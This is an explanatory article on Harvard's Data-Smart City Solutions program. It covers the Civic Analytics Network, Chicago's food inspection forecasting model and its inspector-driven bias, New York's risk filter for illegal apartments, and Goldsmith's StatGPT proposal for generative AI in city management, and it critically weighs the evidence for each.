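# Stephen Goldsmith and Data-Smart City Solutions at Harvard

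## How the program began and how it reaches cities

Data-Smart City Solutions is a Harvard University program that promotes the use of data and, more recently, artificial intelligence in city government. Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, founded it in 2012 and still directs it. The program spent its first nine years at the Ash Center, a research center within the Harvard Kennedy School, and older articles place it there. In 2021 it moved to Harvard's new Bloomberg Center for Cities, where it remains. Any influence the program has on cities comes mostly from its staff's writing about what cities do with data and from bringing together the officials who do that work.

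Goldsmith's interest in the subject goes back to his years as the elected prosecutor of Marion County, Indiana, from 1979 to 1990, according to his biography at Data-Smart City Solutions. Prosecutors there also collect child support. On *The 100th Episode Mailbag!*, an episode of his podcast, he recalled that new technology raised his office's annual collections from $900,000 to $38 million without new hires, and that parents asking about their money then overwhelmed its phone lines. When someone offered him an automated answering system, colleagues objected that it would not work and that poor parents would not know how to use it. He says it took 6,000 calls on the first day. He later became mayor of Indianapolis, where he was known for privatization and public-private partnerships, and in 2000 he was George W. Bush's chief domestic policy adviser in the presidential campaign. In 2010 he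 became a deputy mayor of New York under Michael Bloomberg and pressed for a data analytics center inside city hall. He is now a professor of urban policy at the Kennedy School.

Four terms recur throughout the program's publications. Predictive analytics uses past records to estimate which cases are most likely to have a problem. In *The Case for Government Investment in Analytics* (2019), Jane Wiseman, a Kennedy School fellow, describes a model in Syracuse, New York, that uses records of soil, weather, traffic and paving to rank more than 400 miles of water main by the risk of a break, so that crews can replace the worst pipes first. Open data means government records that anyone can download and reuse. Wiseman reports that after Chicago opened its data portal, the city's health department received 40 percent fewer freedom-of-information requests. The 311 telephone number and app let residents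 of many US cities report non-emergency problems such as potholes. A chief data officer oversees how a city collects, shares and uses its data, and might get the police and housing inspectors to pool their records so that an analyst can see where violent crime and derelict buildings overlap.

When the program started, few cities had such an official. The launch announcement, which The Living Library reproduced, promised a national collection of cases in which cities and private partners had used analytics to solve a problem. The first articles included one on Boston's Adopt-a-Hydrant program and another on predictive technology in policing. Bloomberg Philanthropies and the MacArthur Foundation paid for the launch, though the program's current account of its history names only Bloomberg. Data-Smart City Solutions says its mission is to "catalyze the adoption of data projects" in local government.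 It hopes cities will combine records from several agencies with data from residents to catch problems early. The Knight Foundation now also supports its work on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or analysis in response to plain-language requests), which includes placing fellows in city halls.

Goldsmith worked for Bloomberg, whose foundation funds the program and whose name is on the center that houses it. Goldsmith also has ties to companies with an interest in how cities buy technology. His outside activities, as published by the Harvard Kennedy School, include consulting for Esri, which makes mapping software, and for the waste-technology company Rubicon. Most of the good news about the program comes from people with a stake in it, though that doesn't make its claims wrong.

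### The Civic Analytics Network

In *The Growing Role of the City-Level Chief Data Officer*, a 2024 magazine column, Goldsmith describes how the program's best-known network began. Tom Schenk, then Chicago's chief data officer, called him in 2016. Schenk and six counterparts in other cities thought a working group could help turn their job into a profession. Goldsmith writes that these seven were the only local chief data officers at the time. That is hard to reconcile with *Lessons from Leading CDOs*, in which Wiseman (2017) counted just over a dozen cities with a chief data officer by the end of 2016.

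Accounts also differ on when the network began. Data-Smart City Solutions' page for the network gives 2015, a year earlier than Goldsmith's account. A news report from the time, Government Technology's *Nationwide Network of Urban Chief Data Officers Prompts Collaboration*, explains the difference: the talks began in the summer of 2015, and the network formally started on April 11, 2016.

A grant from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, turned the talks into an organization. The Harvard Ash Center announced 12 founding communities, including New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Seattle and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Their data chiefs would meet in person twice a year and talk by telephone every month. The center also planned a shared mapping site and enlisted data scientists at the University of Chicago to develop projects that several cities could use. Goldsmith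 told Government Technology that he had seen plenty of good work in individual cities but that it "wasn't replicating quickly", and the network was meant to help cities copy that work.

A year later, the Ash Center published a progress report, *Civic Analytics Network* (2017), in its own magazine. By then the network had placed research fellows in five city data offices, where they both documented the work and helped with it. The fellow in New York estimated that he spent about half his day on the city's open data platform. San Diego, Louisville and Kansas City had begun to publish their 311 records in a common format, so that a developer could write a tool once and sell it to all three. The Chicago data scientists were trying to use late payments, code violations and 311 calls to predict which households in South Bend, Indiana, would lose their water supply, hoping that social services could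 step in first. That project was still under way, and the article gives no results.

Much of the exchange was more routine, and probably more useful for that reason. In *Cities, CDOs and the Power of Networking*, Goldsmith and Wiseman describe members sharing source code, job descriptions, requests for proposals and templates for data-sharing agreements. These could save weeks for a new data officer with no staff and no precedent to follow. The members also wrote an open letter to companies that sell open data software, asking for products that made publishing data cheaper and easier. Wiseman, who helped set up the network and so writes as an insider, says in *Data Analytics* (2022) that the vendors did change their practices. She also credits the members with a toolkit on ethics in algorithms.

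The network's most public event was the first Summit on Data-Smart Government, at the Kennedy School. Gover reported for the program, in *The Summit on Data-Smart Government Brings Civic Analytics Leaders to Cambridge*, that it sold out well in advance and had more than thirty sessions, on subjects from the opioid crisis to transportation. The network grew to over two dozen members. The pandemic then stopped the in-person meetings, though members kept in touch.

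Harvard no longer runs the network day to day. The program's page refers readers to the Bloomberg Center for Government Excellence (GovEx) at Johns Hopkins University for current work and members. According to its 2024 impact report, GovEx gathered the network's chief data officers in Washington that April, alongside a celebration of the tenth anniversary of the DATA Act, a federal open data law.

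### What the network's reports argued

Wiseman's *Lessons from Leading CDOs* offered guidance for a job that had no handbook. Her first piece of advice was that a chief data officer needs the backing of the mayor or county executive, with the money and authority that come with it. She also held that ordinary management skill speeds up the work, and that a city has to put its records in order before anyone can analyze them. As demand for their help grows, chief data officers have to turn down some work and focus on problems that matter to policy.

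The advice is sensible, but it rests on testimony. insideBIGDATA reported that Wiseman made field visits around the country and collected advice from serving officials and outside experts. For the profiles of individual cities, she relied largely on the network's own fellows, whose job, according to Data-Smart City Solutions, was to document and share their cities' successes. Nobody compared cities that followed the advice with cities that did not. Wiseman's 2022 report does include one failure, which suggests that a mayor's support achieves little without enough staff. Kansas City appointed a chief innovation officer in 2013 and put the post in the mayor's office, but gave it little staff. Three people held the post for short periods, and after 2019 the city left it empty for a time.

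By 2019 the question had shifted from how to do the job to whether it was worth funding. Wiseman wrote *The Case for Government Investment in Analytics* to give officials arguments they could use in seeking a budget for analytics. She sorts the value of analytics into three kinds: money saved or recovered, better services, and greater public trust. A budget director would be most likely to notice the financial cases.

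| City | Return | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Louisville | $5 for every $1 spent on innovation, data and performance work | A 2015 document by the nonprofit Results for America |
| Cincinnati | $6.1 million in value over two years, for about $700,000 | A magazine article |
| Kansas City | Overdue tax collections up from $1.1 million to $3.2 million a year, put at eight times the cost | An email from the city's chief data officer |

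These numbers are less reliable than they look in a table. In Kansas City, the data team's analysis led the city to change how it handled cases and to assign two employees to chase late payers. Some of the extra $2.1 million must have come from those two employees' work, which can't be separated from the analysts' in the figures. The sources also had reasons to favor good results, since a city's data office benefits from reporting a good return and Wiseman says she was looking for success stories. A larger problem is that a city has to measure a service before a project starts to show that the project saved money, and Wiseman writes that governments seldom do.

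The paper does include two randomized experiments, which are a far better kind of evidence. Kansas City sent a plain-language renewal notice to a random sample of more than 6,000 businesses, which were 22 percent more likely to renew their licenses than the control group. In Buenos Aires, researchers tested 2,000 residents online and found that trust in the city government was ten percent higher among those who saw good results from its efforts. Both findings are useful to a mayor, but they concern letter writing and publicity, and neither experiment measured what a city would gain by hiring data scientists.

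### The other channels

The rest of the program's output reaches different people. The case library, which Data-Smart City Solutions now describes as a catalogue of more than 100 uses of civic data, suits officials who want to start a data project and need to see that somebody has done it before. Gover also wrote a guide for these officials, based on the network's experience. StateScoop, a news site on government technology, summarized its steps as identifying the problem, checking whether the data are ready, setting the project's scope, running a pilot, and then applying the model at scale. Goldsmith's regular columns in *Governing* and *Government Technology* reach a wider readership of state and local officials.

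The podcast, the Data-Smart City Pod, began in 2021. Goldsmith interviews mayors, city technology chiefs and scholars, and he has said he wants to reach people who might not otherwise hear these stories. In *Shaping Smarter Cities*, the Bloomberg Center for Cities reported more than 15,000 downloads in over 100 countries. At 15 to 20 episodes a year, that is probably a few hundred downloads an episode. This is a small audience, though it could still be a good one if the right people are listening.

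The Project on Municipal Innovation, which Goldsmith has led since 2006, is older than Data-Smart City Solutions and was the model for the Civic Analytics Network. It brings mayors' chiefs of staff together twice a year. According to the Bloomberg Center for Cities, the members come from the 35 largest US cities and have heard more than 200 expert speakers. These meetings are probably the program's best chance of changing what a city does, because a chief of staff can get the mayor to order a project that a chief data officer could only recommend. Their influence is probably also the hardest to trace, since any decision that follows will have had many other causes.

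### Activity and change

The numbers of members, speakers, episodes and downloads measure the program's activity. They show that busy officials think the program is worth their time, and several have said so warmly, but they don't show that a city inspected, repaired or answered anything differently as a result. For example, the Bloomberg Center reports that chiefs of staff left one meeting with "concrete action plans" on economic mobility and minority homeownership, but it does not report what became of the plans.

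San Francisco's Data Academy, which trains city employees to work with data, is the clearest example of a practice spreading from one city to another. Goldsmith and Wiseman wrote that several other cities had copied it. Kansas City was one of them, and according to Wiseman's 2022 report, it trained hundreds of staff before the pandemic. Both cities belonged to the network, but Wiseman does not say that the idea spread through it. Kansas City's data team was eager to borrow from other cities anyway, and also sent people to Denver to learn how that city trained its staff in process improvement.

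GovEx comes closer to measuring change when it reports on a separate program it runs, the City Data Alliance, which coaches mayors and their staff. It counts 13 cities that have hired new chief data officers, which is at least something the cities themselves did. But the figure still comes from the organization that coached them, and some of those cities might have hired anyway.

No outside evaluation of the Harvard program's influence appears to exist. The nearest research, *Diffusion of Data-Driven Practices* (Puttick, Fiedler and Park, 2022), examines how cities learn from other cities, using a survey of US local government professionals about which cities they regard as exemplars in the use of data. A similar survey could measure how often officials first heard of a practice through a Harvard meeting or article before adopting it.

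## Predicting risk in Chicago restaurants and New York buildings

The program's influence on cities is hard to trace, but some of the projects it publicized are easier to check. Chicago released the code and data behind its food inspection model, and two groups of university researchers have since analyzed it in detail. New York released much less about its model for finding dangerous housing, so most of what is known about its results comes from the office that built it.

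### How Chicago's model works

Chicago has more than 15,000 food establishments and about three dozen inspectors, who visit most establishments twice a year. Inspectors find a critical violation on roughly 15 percent of visits. Under the food code before July 2018, that meant a breach that posed an immediate health hazard, most commonly food kept at the wrong temperature. The city used to inspect establishments without trying to reach the most likely offenders first. A team under Tom Schenk, the chief data officer who later helped start the Harvard network, set out to change the order of inspections, with unpaid help from data scientists at the insurer Allstate.

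*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) describes the result most fully. The team trained the model on 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014, of which 14.1 percent had found a critical violation. Ten of the model's 16 predictors describe the restaurant and its surroundings: whether the last inspection found a critical violation, whether it found a serious one (the next level down), how long ago it took place, whether the business license is more than four years old, whether the restaurant has an alcohol license, whether it has a tobacco license, the day's high temperature, and recent levels of nearby burglaries, sanitation complaints and requests for new garbage carts. The other six identify the inspector's group. To protect individual inspectors, the city sorted them into six groups by how often they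 cited critical violations, and named the groups after Chicago's rail lines.

The team then used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It gives each predictor a weight, called a coefficient. If *p* is the probability of a critical violation, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₆*x*₁₆

where each *x* is a fact about the inspection and each *b* is its coefficient. A positive coefficient raises the probability and a negative one lowers it. The probability is the risk score, and sorting restaurants from the highest score to the lowest gives the new order of visits. In practice, the city's director of food protection considers the scores along with other knowledge and then draws up the schedule. The inspectors don't see the scores.

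### The test on past inspections

In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in their normal order and found critical violations at 258 of them, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. They visited 141 of those 258 (55 percent) in the first half of the period. The analysts then scored all the establishments and reordered the visits by score, keeping the number per day the same. In the new order, inspectors would have visited 178 of the 258 (69 percent) in the first half. On average, they would have reached an establishment with a critical violation about 7.4 days sooner.

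The test was a simulation using past inspections. The total was 258 in either order, so the gain was entirely in timing. Kannan and colleagues report that this gain varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 days, more than three times the average. Some restaurants with violations moved later in the schedule.

The simulation also assumes that a restaurant cited on one day would have been cited on any other day in the two months. Kannan and colleagues doubt this. In 8,783 inspections of the 51 most common restaurant chains, they found that two temperature-related violations were more frequent in warmer months. A kitchen that fails in early September might pass in late October.

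### Strict and lenient inspectors

In these figures from Kannan and colleagues, the strongest predictor in the model is the inspector's group, not anything about the restaurant.

| Inspector group | Inspections in training records | Share finding a critical violation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 1.555 |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 0.950 |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 0.202 |
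| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | −0.244 |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | −0.697 |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | −1.306 |

Suppose two restaurants differ only in their past violations and their inspectors. The first has no past violation and a purple inspector, which gives it 1.555. The second had a critical violation last time and has a brown inspector, which gives it −1.306 + 0.427, or −0.879. The difference is 2.434. Because the model works with the logarithm of the odds, the first restaurant's odds of a critical violation are *e* to the power 2.434 times the second's, or about 11 times. If the restaurant with the bad record had a 5 percent chance of a citation, the one with the clean record would have about a 38 percent chance.

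Researchers disagree about which inspector the predictor refers to. Kannan and colleagues write that it records who inspected the restaurant last time. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, take it to be the inspector who makes the visit being scored. (An earlier version of their paper swaps the coefficients for past critical and past serious violations, which would make the ratio in the example about 13.) The city's own list of predictors has "Inspector assigned", which fits the second reading better but doesn't settle the question. If the predictor is the previous inspector, a restaurant moves up the list because its last inspector was strict, which Kannan and colleagues call unfair because owners have no control over who inspects them. If it is the current inspector, the model is partly predicting how strict that inspector will be.

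The gap in citation rates between purple and brown inspectors comes mainly from the inspectors, not from purple inspectors having worse restaurants. Singh and colleagues checked this by looking at restaurants that inspectors from more than one group had visited, which were the majority. Purple inspectors cited critical violations in 40 percent of those visits and brown inspectors in 2.5 percent, almost the same as their overall rates. A low rate doesn't have to mean carelessness, since some inspectors may help an owner fix a problem on the spot instead of writing it up.

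Each inspector works in a limited part of the city, so differences between inspectors show up as differences between neighborhoods. In the city's data, purple inspectors made 493 visits on the Far North Side and none on the Northwest or Southwest Sides, where brown inspectors made 856. Singh and colleagues repeated the city's simulation over 16 two-month periods. In the order inspectors actually followed, critical violations took about the same time to find in all nine regions of the city. In the model's order, violations were found faster than the citywide average in four regions and slower in five, including two where they took at least 10 days longer than average to find. The researchers found only small differences by race or income, though they aren't sure their method could measure those well.

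They then looked for a fairer approach. Retraining the model without the inspector groups helped less than one might expect, because other predictors are correlated with the groups. Three more elaborate ways of retraining it also left sizable gaps between regions. Two changes in how the city could use the existing model worked better. The city could set the inspector coefficients to zero when scoring restaurants, or it could give each group of inspectors its own list and use the scores only to reorder visits within it. The separate lists almost removed the differences between purple and brown inspectors and closed the gap between the North and Northwest Sides.

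In simulation, both changes find violations somewhat later than the city's method, which sorted all the visits by the model's unaltered scores. Singh and colleagues point out that some of the city's lead may be illusory. Its simulation placed all 99 visits tied to the purple group among the first 234. If purple inspectors had to make those visits themselves, they would do two months of work in about nine days and then have nothing to do. No health department could run that way, so 7.4 days is probably more than any workable schedule would have saved.

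### What happened after 2015

The health department began using the scores for daily scheduling in early 2015. It planned to evaluate the program after a year, according to a CityLab article that Braverman (2016) quotes in *Chicago leads in predicting food safety violations*. The closest thing to a public evaluation is the work of Kannan and colleagues, who compared inspections before and after January 2015, using 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 that followed complaints.

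They reasoned that if routine visits caught problems sooner, diners would have less to complain about, and inspectors following up complaints would find fewer violations. Instead, violation rates rose in both routine and complaint inspections. Inspectors might have become stricter after better training, or the mix of restaurants might have changed. Health department staff who saw the figures suggested that the rise came from changes the department had made to its inspection program after feedback from the state.

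The records can't separate the model's effect from everything else that changed, so they don't show that the model failed. The city could have measured that effect by using the scores in some districts and the old order in others for a year.

A higher violation rate would be a poor measure of success anyway, because routine inspections have to cover every restaurant and are meant to reduce violations. Between November 2016 and March 2017, Chicago also tried a system that flagged restaurants from Google users' searches and locations. Inspectors found critical violations at 52.3 percent of the flagged restaurants, compared with 22.7 percent on routine visits. But the system led to only 132 inspections, while inspectors made 9,495 routine visits in the same period.

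### How the story was told, and who copied the model

Data-Smart City Solutions' main article on the project, Sean Thornton's *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting*, clearly explains the most important point, that inspectors would find violations sooner, not find more of them. It also explains that the comparison was a simulation. But Thornton's list of predictors leaves out the inspector, so a reader would conclude that the predictions depended only on restaurants' own records and surroundings. He also writes that all the data came from the city's public portal, although the city says the inspector data did not. The omission may have been innocent. Slides that Thornton later presented with Schenk, in *Analytics*, list the assigned inspector but don't show how much that predictor matters.

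Goldsmith was more enthusiastic, calling the project a "breakthrough of enormous importance" in *Chicago's Data-Powered Recipe for Food Safety*. He wrote that the city ran a simulation and then used the forecast to allocate inspections, and that this sped up the discovery of violations by seven days. His account reads as though inspectors had followed the new order in the pilot. He mentioned that Bloomberg Philanthropies gave Chicago $1 million for its analytics platform, but not that the foundation had helped pay for the launch of his own program.

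The Civic Consulting Alliance, a partner in the project, went further. Its *Big data meets food safety in public-private analytics collaboration* credits the project with identifying four percent more critical violations. Reordering a fixed list of past inspections can't increase the number of violations found, and the excerpted claim does not appear in the city's account of the test.

Goldsmith expected other cities to benefit from the code, which Chicago published in November 2014. More than a year later, Spector reported in *Chicago Is Predicting Food Safety Violations. Why Aren't Other Cities?* that only one local government, Montgomery County, Maryland, had tried to use it. The county hired a company called Open Data Nation to adapt the model. The head of the company ran a two-month test in fall 2015 and reported 27 percent more violations in the first month than under the usual schedule,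 and violations found three days earlier. Route Fifty (2016) reported estimated staff savings of $2 million a year. These results are encouraging, but the company was testing its own product.

Others may have used the code later. By August 2024 people had made 130 copies of it on the software site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *food-inspections-evaluation*, but making a copy takes one click and doesn't mean that a city used the model. Free code spares a city the programming, but the city still needs its own inspection records in usable form, someone to retrain the model, and a manager willing to schedule inspections by it.

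It's unclear whether Chicago still uses the model. In July 2018 the city adopted a new food code that organized violations differently, so the outcome the model was built to predict changed. Kannan and colleagues suggested matching the old violations to the new ones and retraining the model. The public code on GitHub has not changed since April 2019, but the city could be running a private version.

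### New York's illegal apartments

Michael Flowers began New York's analytics work alone in a cubicle. In *Beyond Open Data*, his chapter of *Beyond Transparency*, he recalls that he joined the Bloomberg administration at the end of 2009 and took almost a year and a half to produce a result that anyone could act on. He doesn't mention Goldsmith, who had pressed for such work while deputy mayor, so it is hard to say how much credit Goldsmith deserves. In April 2013 the mayor formally established the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics, with Flowers in charge.

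The first useful result concerned housing. In spring 2011, fires in the Bronx and Brooklyn killed five people in unsafe apartment buildings. Some landlords illegally divide apartments and houses to collect more rent. They put deadbolts on bedroom doors and let the rooms separately, or set up beds next to boilers in the basement. The Department of Buildings receives about 25,000 complaints a year about such conversions and has about 200 inspectors, according to the NYC Mayor's Office of Data Analytics. Most complaints come through 311 from neighbors, who are usually guessing from the trash or the number of people coming and going. Only about 8 percent lead inspectors to a truly dangerous home.

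Inspectors used to take complaints in the order they arrived. To rank the complaints, the analysts combined five years of fire records with building, construction and violation data from 19 other agencies. The chief inspector of the city's task force on illegal conversions told them that recently renovated brickwork suggested an owner who put some effort into the property, so they looked for records of care, such as a permit to renovate a facade, and of financial trouble, such as a tax lien. Fires were associated with a building's age, size and value, with unpaid taxes or mortgage liens, with earlier complaints, and with where the complaint had come from.

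The office tried the ranking in Queens for 60 days by emailing inspectors a daily list. Citywide use required working with a decades-old mainframe, so programmers built a tool that caught each new complaint on its way from 311, checked it against the risk rules and passed it on with a risk label. Flowers insisted on this approach because he thought new forms and training would make a project fail. The inspectors could still reorder the list using their own experience.

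The NYC Mayor's Office of Data Analytics' *NYC by the Numbers* (2013) states that by targeting 30 percent of complaints, the department would catch 70 percent of the bad outcomes. The report counted about 18,000 complaints a year, about 1,400 of which involved homes dangerous enough for the city to order people out. On those numbers, about 18 percent of the high-risk complaints would lead to a dangerous home, compared with 8 percent of all complaints. That would help an inspector decide where to go first, but it would also leave about 420 dangerous homes a year among the low-risk complaints.

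The analysts built the filter from past cases, and these figures describe what it should achieve. Flowers proposed judging it by vacate orders, which clear people out of dangerous buildings, because deadly fires are too rare to measure. But neither his chapter nor the annual report's account of the filter gives the share of inspections that ended in a vacate order before and after the city adopted it. As in Chicago, the total was not supposed to change, because inspectors would eventually get to every complaint. The gain was in reaching the worst ones after perhaps three days instead of thirty.

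The office's work with the Fire Department allows a better comparison, because there was an earlier model. The department inspects more than 25,000 buildings a year on its own initiative, and had first ranked them with weights drawn from focus group discussions. That ranking did about as well as picking buildings at random. After the analysts recalculated the weights from historical fires, the first quarter of inspections would find about 70 percent of the dangerous buildings. The report doesn't state whether the analysts tested the new weights on fires excluded from the calculation, and a model usually appears more accurate on the cases used to build it.

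### What the Comptroller found

A decade later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit of the New York City Department of Buildings' Enforcement* found that enforcement still relied almost exclusively on 311 complaints. The audit, completed in 2025, covers one- and two-family homes from 2022 to early 2024. In 2022 and 2023 there were 74,035 complaints about these homes and 71,954 attempted inspections, and the department could name no other routine means of checking existing homes. The department replied that it also hears from construction professionals, other agencies and its own inspectors, but gave no figures.

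The filter was designed to sort complaints, so the audit doesn't contradict the early results. But it shows that sorting can do little about a dangerous basement that nobody has reported. It also raises a question of fairness that the analytics office's accounts barely address. Seven of the ten districts with the most heavily penalized homes had household incomes below the city median. The Comptroller points out that the department can't know whether these districts have the most violations or just the most complaints. Housing advocates suspect that some developers report homeowners in order to buy them out. The auditors could neither confirm nor rule this out because most complaints are anonymous. The department denies that its enforcement falls unfairly on poorer districts and says it applies the same rules everywhere.

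A filter that counts earlier complaints and unpaid taxes as signs of danger could make such a pattern worse by sending inspectors soonest to owners who are short of money or whose neighbors complain a lot. That order could still be justified if those homes really are more likely to burn. Nobody has published an analysis of New York's filter like the ones of Chicago's model, and the city may no longer use it in its original form. By 2018 a task force was handling the riskiest 5 percent of complaints. In September of that year, the analytics office was revising the model and promising to publish the new version with its code and performance.

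## Generative AI for managing services and listening to residents

Specialists had to build the models in Chicago and New York, and each model worked for only one kind of question. Goldsmith has more recently proposed using generative AI, first to help city halls hear from residents who never call or come to a meeting, and later to let many more city employees query the data themselves.

### The Responsive City Cycle

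In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, *The Responsive City Cycle* (Goldsmith and Gardner, 2022) described a loop in which a city listens to residents, interprets what it hears and acts on it. This builds trust, which makes it easier for the city to listen again. Listening can be active, when residents make an effort by going to a meeting or calling 311, or passive, when the city learns from air-quality sensors or public posts on social media.

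They wanted more passive listening because active listening reaches so few people. As deputy mayor of New York, Goldsmith held six neighborhood meetings a week and still heard from too few residents. Even 311 misses problems. Amen Ra Mashariki, a former chief data officer of New York, noticed that 311 no longer seemed to get rat reports from the housing complex where he grew up. When he visited, the maintenance manager told him that the rats were still there, but people had stopped reporting them because nothing seemed to happen.

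Goldsmith and Gardner warn that a city will lose trust if it collects data and does nothing with it. Their best example of a city acting on its data is Oakland's $100 million paving plan of 2019, which gave more money for local streets to areas with bad roads and underserved residents. People in some wealthier neighborhoods booed the official who explained it. Goldsmith and Gardner credit the plan with improving the city's relations with neglected neighborhoods, but they give no measure of trust before and after, which is a weakness in a theory meant to explain how cities gain trust.

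### Boston's experiment with 311 data

In 2023 Boston tried generative AI on its own records. Goldsmith and Santiago Garces, the city's chief information officer and a senior fellow of Goldsmith's program, describe the experiment in *Boston experimented with using generative AI for governing. It went surprisingly well*. The city uploaded 311 data to an OpenAI tool and asked it to "suggest interesting analyses". The tool suggested looking at how case times changed and comparing neighborhoods. It could also draw graphs and maps on request.

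Any analyst would have thought of both, but the appeal was that other employees could get the same analysis without waiting for an analyst. Garces and Goldsmith thought that staff with no technical background could do this with a little training, but they also wrote that public employees would need better data skills to check whether a tool had followed the right steps. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because the people who gain most from such a tool are the least able to spot its mistakes.

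### How Stat programs work

Goldsmith's larger plan for AI starts from the Stat program, a management system in which senior officials regularly question managers about their performance data. The New York police began the first, CompStat, under Bill Bratton in the 1990s. Martin O'Malley, then mayor of Baltimore, applied the idea to municipal services as CitiStat. *Transforming City Operations with StatGPT* (Goldsmith, 2025) describes meetings in which precinct commanders or department heads put their latest figures on large screens and their superiors press them to explain, for example, why robberies are up on a certain block or why restaurant inspections are down that quarter.

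He credits the meetings with keeping managers focused on results and exposing hidden problems. Baltimore, he writes, saved millions on overtime linked to absenteeism, and "crime in New York plunged". Crime did plunge, but CompStat's role is disputed. The economist Steven Levitt, in *Understanding Why Crime Fell in the 1990s* (2004), pointed out that crime in New York began to fall before Bratton took over, that the police force grew greatly that decade, and that crime also fell in cities that hadn't changed how they policed. CompStat may still have helped, but we can't tell from the timing how much.

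Goldsmith calls a well-run Stat program the gold standard of performance management, but he thinks the model is outdated. His main complaint, on Data-Smart City Solutions' podcast episode *Generative AI and the Possibility Government*, is that it is hierarchical, with the chief thinking of the questions, a specialist analyzing the data, and everyone else answering. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Stat, Meet AI*, he and Garces add that even the best programs depended on strong personalities like Bratton's and often looked at one department at a time.

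### What StatGPT would change

StatGPT is Goldsmith's proposal to add generative AI to Stat programs. It is a way of managing a city that could use various tools, rather than a single product. He first developed the idea in 2023, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' summary page, *StatGPT*, and published the full paper in July 2025. The table draws on the paper and his later descriptions.

| | Traditional Stat program | StatGPT |
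|---|---|---|
| Who asks the questions | Senior officials, with a few analysts | Managers and frontline staff as well |
| Data | Mostly one department's figures | 311, permit, cost and response-time data from several departments, plus contracts and regulations |
| What comes back | Figures for the next scheduled meeting | Charts, maps and comparisons with similar teams, on request |
| The manager's role | Explaining results to superiors | Finding problems and their causes before superiors ask |

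In *StatGPT*, an August 2025 podcast episode from Data-Smart City Solutions, Garces discussed the example of a deputy in Boston's waste management team who wants to know why trucks keep missing trash pickups. In a traditional program, the question would probably come from above, and the deputy would have to wait for an analyst. With StatGPT, the deputy types the question, and the system finds the missed-pickup complaints in the 311 records, counts them by date and neighborhood, and returns a chart and a map. The deputy can then ask whether misses are more common after snow or near the start of the school year, and whether rat complaints follow them. With recycling and composting data added, the deputy could also look for ways to reduce the amount of trash to collect.

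All of this is useful, but the map shows where people complain about missed pickups, which may not be where pickups are missed. If people on some streets have given up calling, as people in Mashariki's old building did, the deputy will see few complaints there and may send the extra truck elsewhere. Making 311 data easier to analyze doesn't fix this, and it could make the problem worse if more decisions depend on the same records.

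The numbers also have to be right. Walter, Portalatin-Mendez and colleagues, in *Enhancing Urban Data Analysis through Large Language Models*, tried ChatGPT on New York's 35.4 million 311 requests and found that it could describe small samples but missed long-term patterns. That was an older model, and a newer system can have a database do the counting. The International Monetary Fund does this with an unrelated tool also called StatGPT. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026) describes how the fund's researchers asked ordinary chatbots for the growth rates of seven leading economies, entering the same request ten times in one conversation. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *StatGPT*, the chatbots often gave plausible but wrong figures. The fund's tool therefore uses AI only to write the query and takes the numbers from official sources.

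A manager can draw the wrong conclusion from correct numbers. Goldsmith and Garces want supervisors to compare their units with others doing similar work, but a crew with narrow streets and old trucks will look slow next to one with wider streets and newer trucks. Christian Schuster, an Oxford professor of public management, argues in *Performance, not theatre* that AI and digital records have made performance easier to measure than ever, but won't stop governments from repeating old measurement mistakes.

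### What cities have built

In 2025 the program invited city officials to Harvard to try the idea. *Stat, Meet AI* puts the number of cities that came at 10, while the podcast, which Goldsmith and Garces recorded about ten days after the event, puts it at 14. No account explains the difference, but 14 is probably right, since the program's later publications repeat it. The session had support from NTT, a technology firm, and Zencity, which sells cities software for surveying residents and following their social media posts.

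Garces asked the officials to turn something that already helped cities solve problems into a small AI tool. In about two hours they made around 15 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and reference material. Seattle's table came up with a "chatalyst" that answers questions about 311 data with charts and maps. Garces stressed that nobody expected these tools to go into everyday use, and that the organizers would spend six months working out which were worth developing. It is unclear whether any city has since adopted one.

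The workshops led to a workbook, Data-Smart City Solutions' *Enacting StatGPT*, which the program released in June 2026. It helps city staff review their current processes and develop prototypes in three areas: diagnosing performance and choosing how to measure it; standardizing work; and visualization, communication and community engagement. Marcelle Momha and Betsy Gardner, who wrote the workbook, also wrote a journal paper, Momha and Gardner's *Enacting StatGPT*, in which they call their proposals a "strategic opinion" and not finished blueprints. That description seems to fit StatGPT as a whole.

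Boston has come closest to a working version. In *Agentic AI Comes to City Hall*, a March 2026 episode of Data-Smart City Solutions' podcast, Garces described a server that connects AI systems to the city's open data portal. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to reach outside data and software. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools and data to carry out a task in several steps, can search the portal for relevant datasets, look up what each column means and run a query. An employee no longer has to know, for example, that the city files road data under "PWD", for Public Works Department. Garces asked his own version how Boston could respond better to snow, and it compared response times across years and neighborhoods before suggesting improvements. He didn't say whether the suggestions were good or whether the city had followed them.

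San Jose has gone further in training ordinary staff. Governing's *San Jose Wants Its Workforce to Make Their Own AI Assistants* reports that about 50 employees had finished a course in building these tools, and one had made an assistant that finds recurring patterns in 311 data. City officials say the tools save time. This closely matches what Goldsmith has in mind, although the article doesn't connect it to the Harvard workshops.

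The best measured result comes from Boston's website search, which has little to do with Stat meetings. The old search matched exact words, so someone who typed "cat" might miss a page about pets. The AI version looks for related meanings. Reports of the gain have varied. Garces first said that people were 30 percent happier with the results, and *Stat, Meet AI* later said that satisfaction had quadrupled. By March 2026, when the new search went live across the site, he had tens of thousands of pieces of feedback, with 34 percent positive for the AI search and 10 percent for the old one. That is a large improvement, though about two-thirds of the feedback on the AI search was still not positive. City employees, who had learned which words worked in the old search, complained that those words no longer worked.

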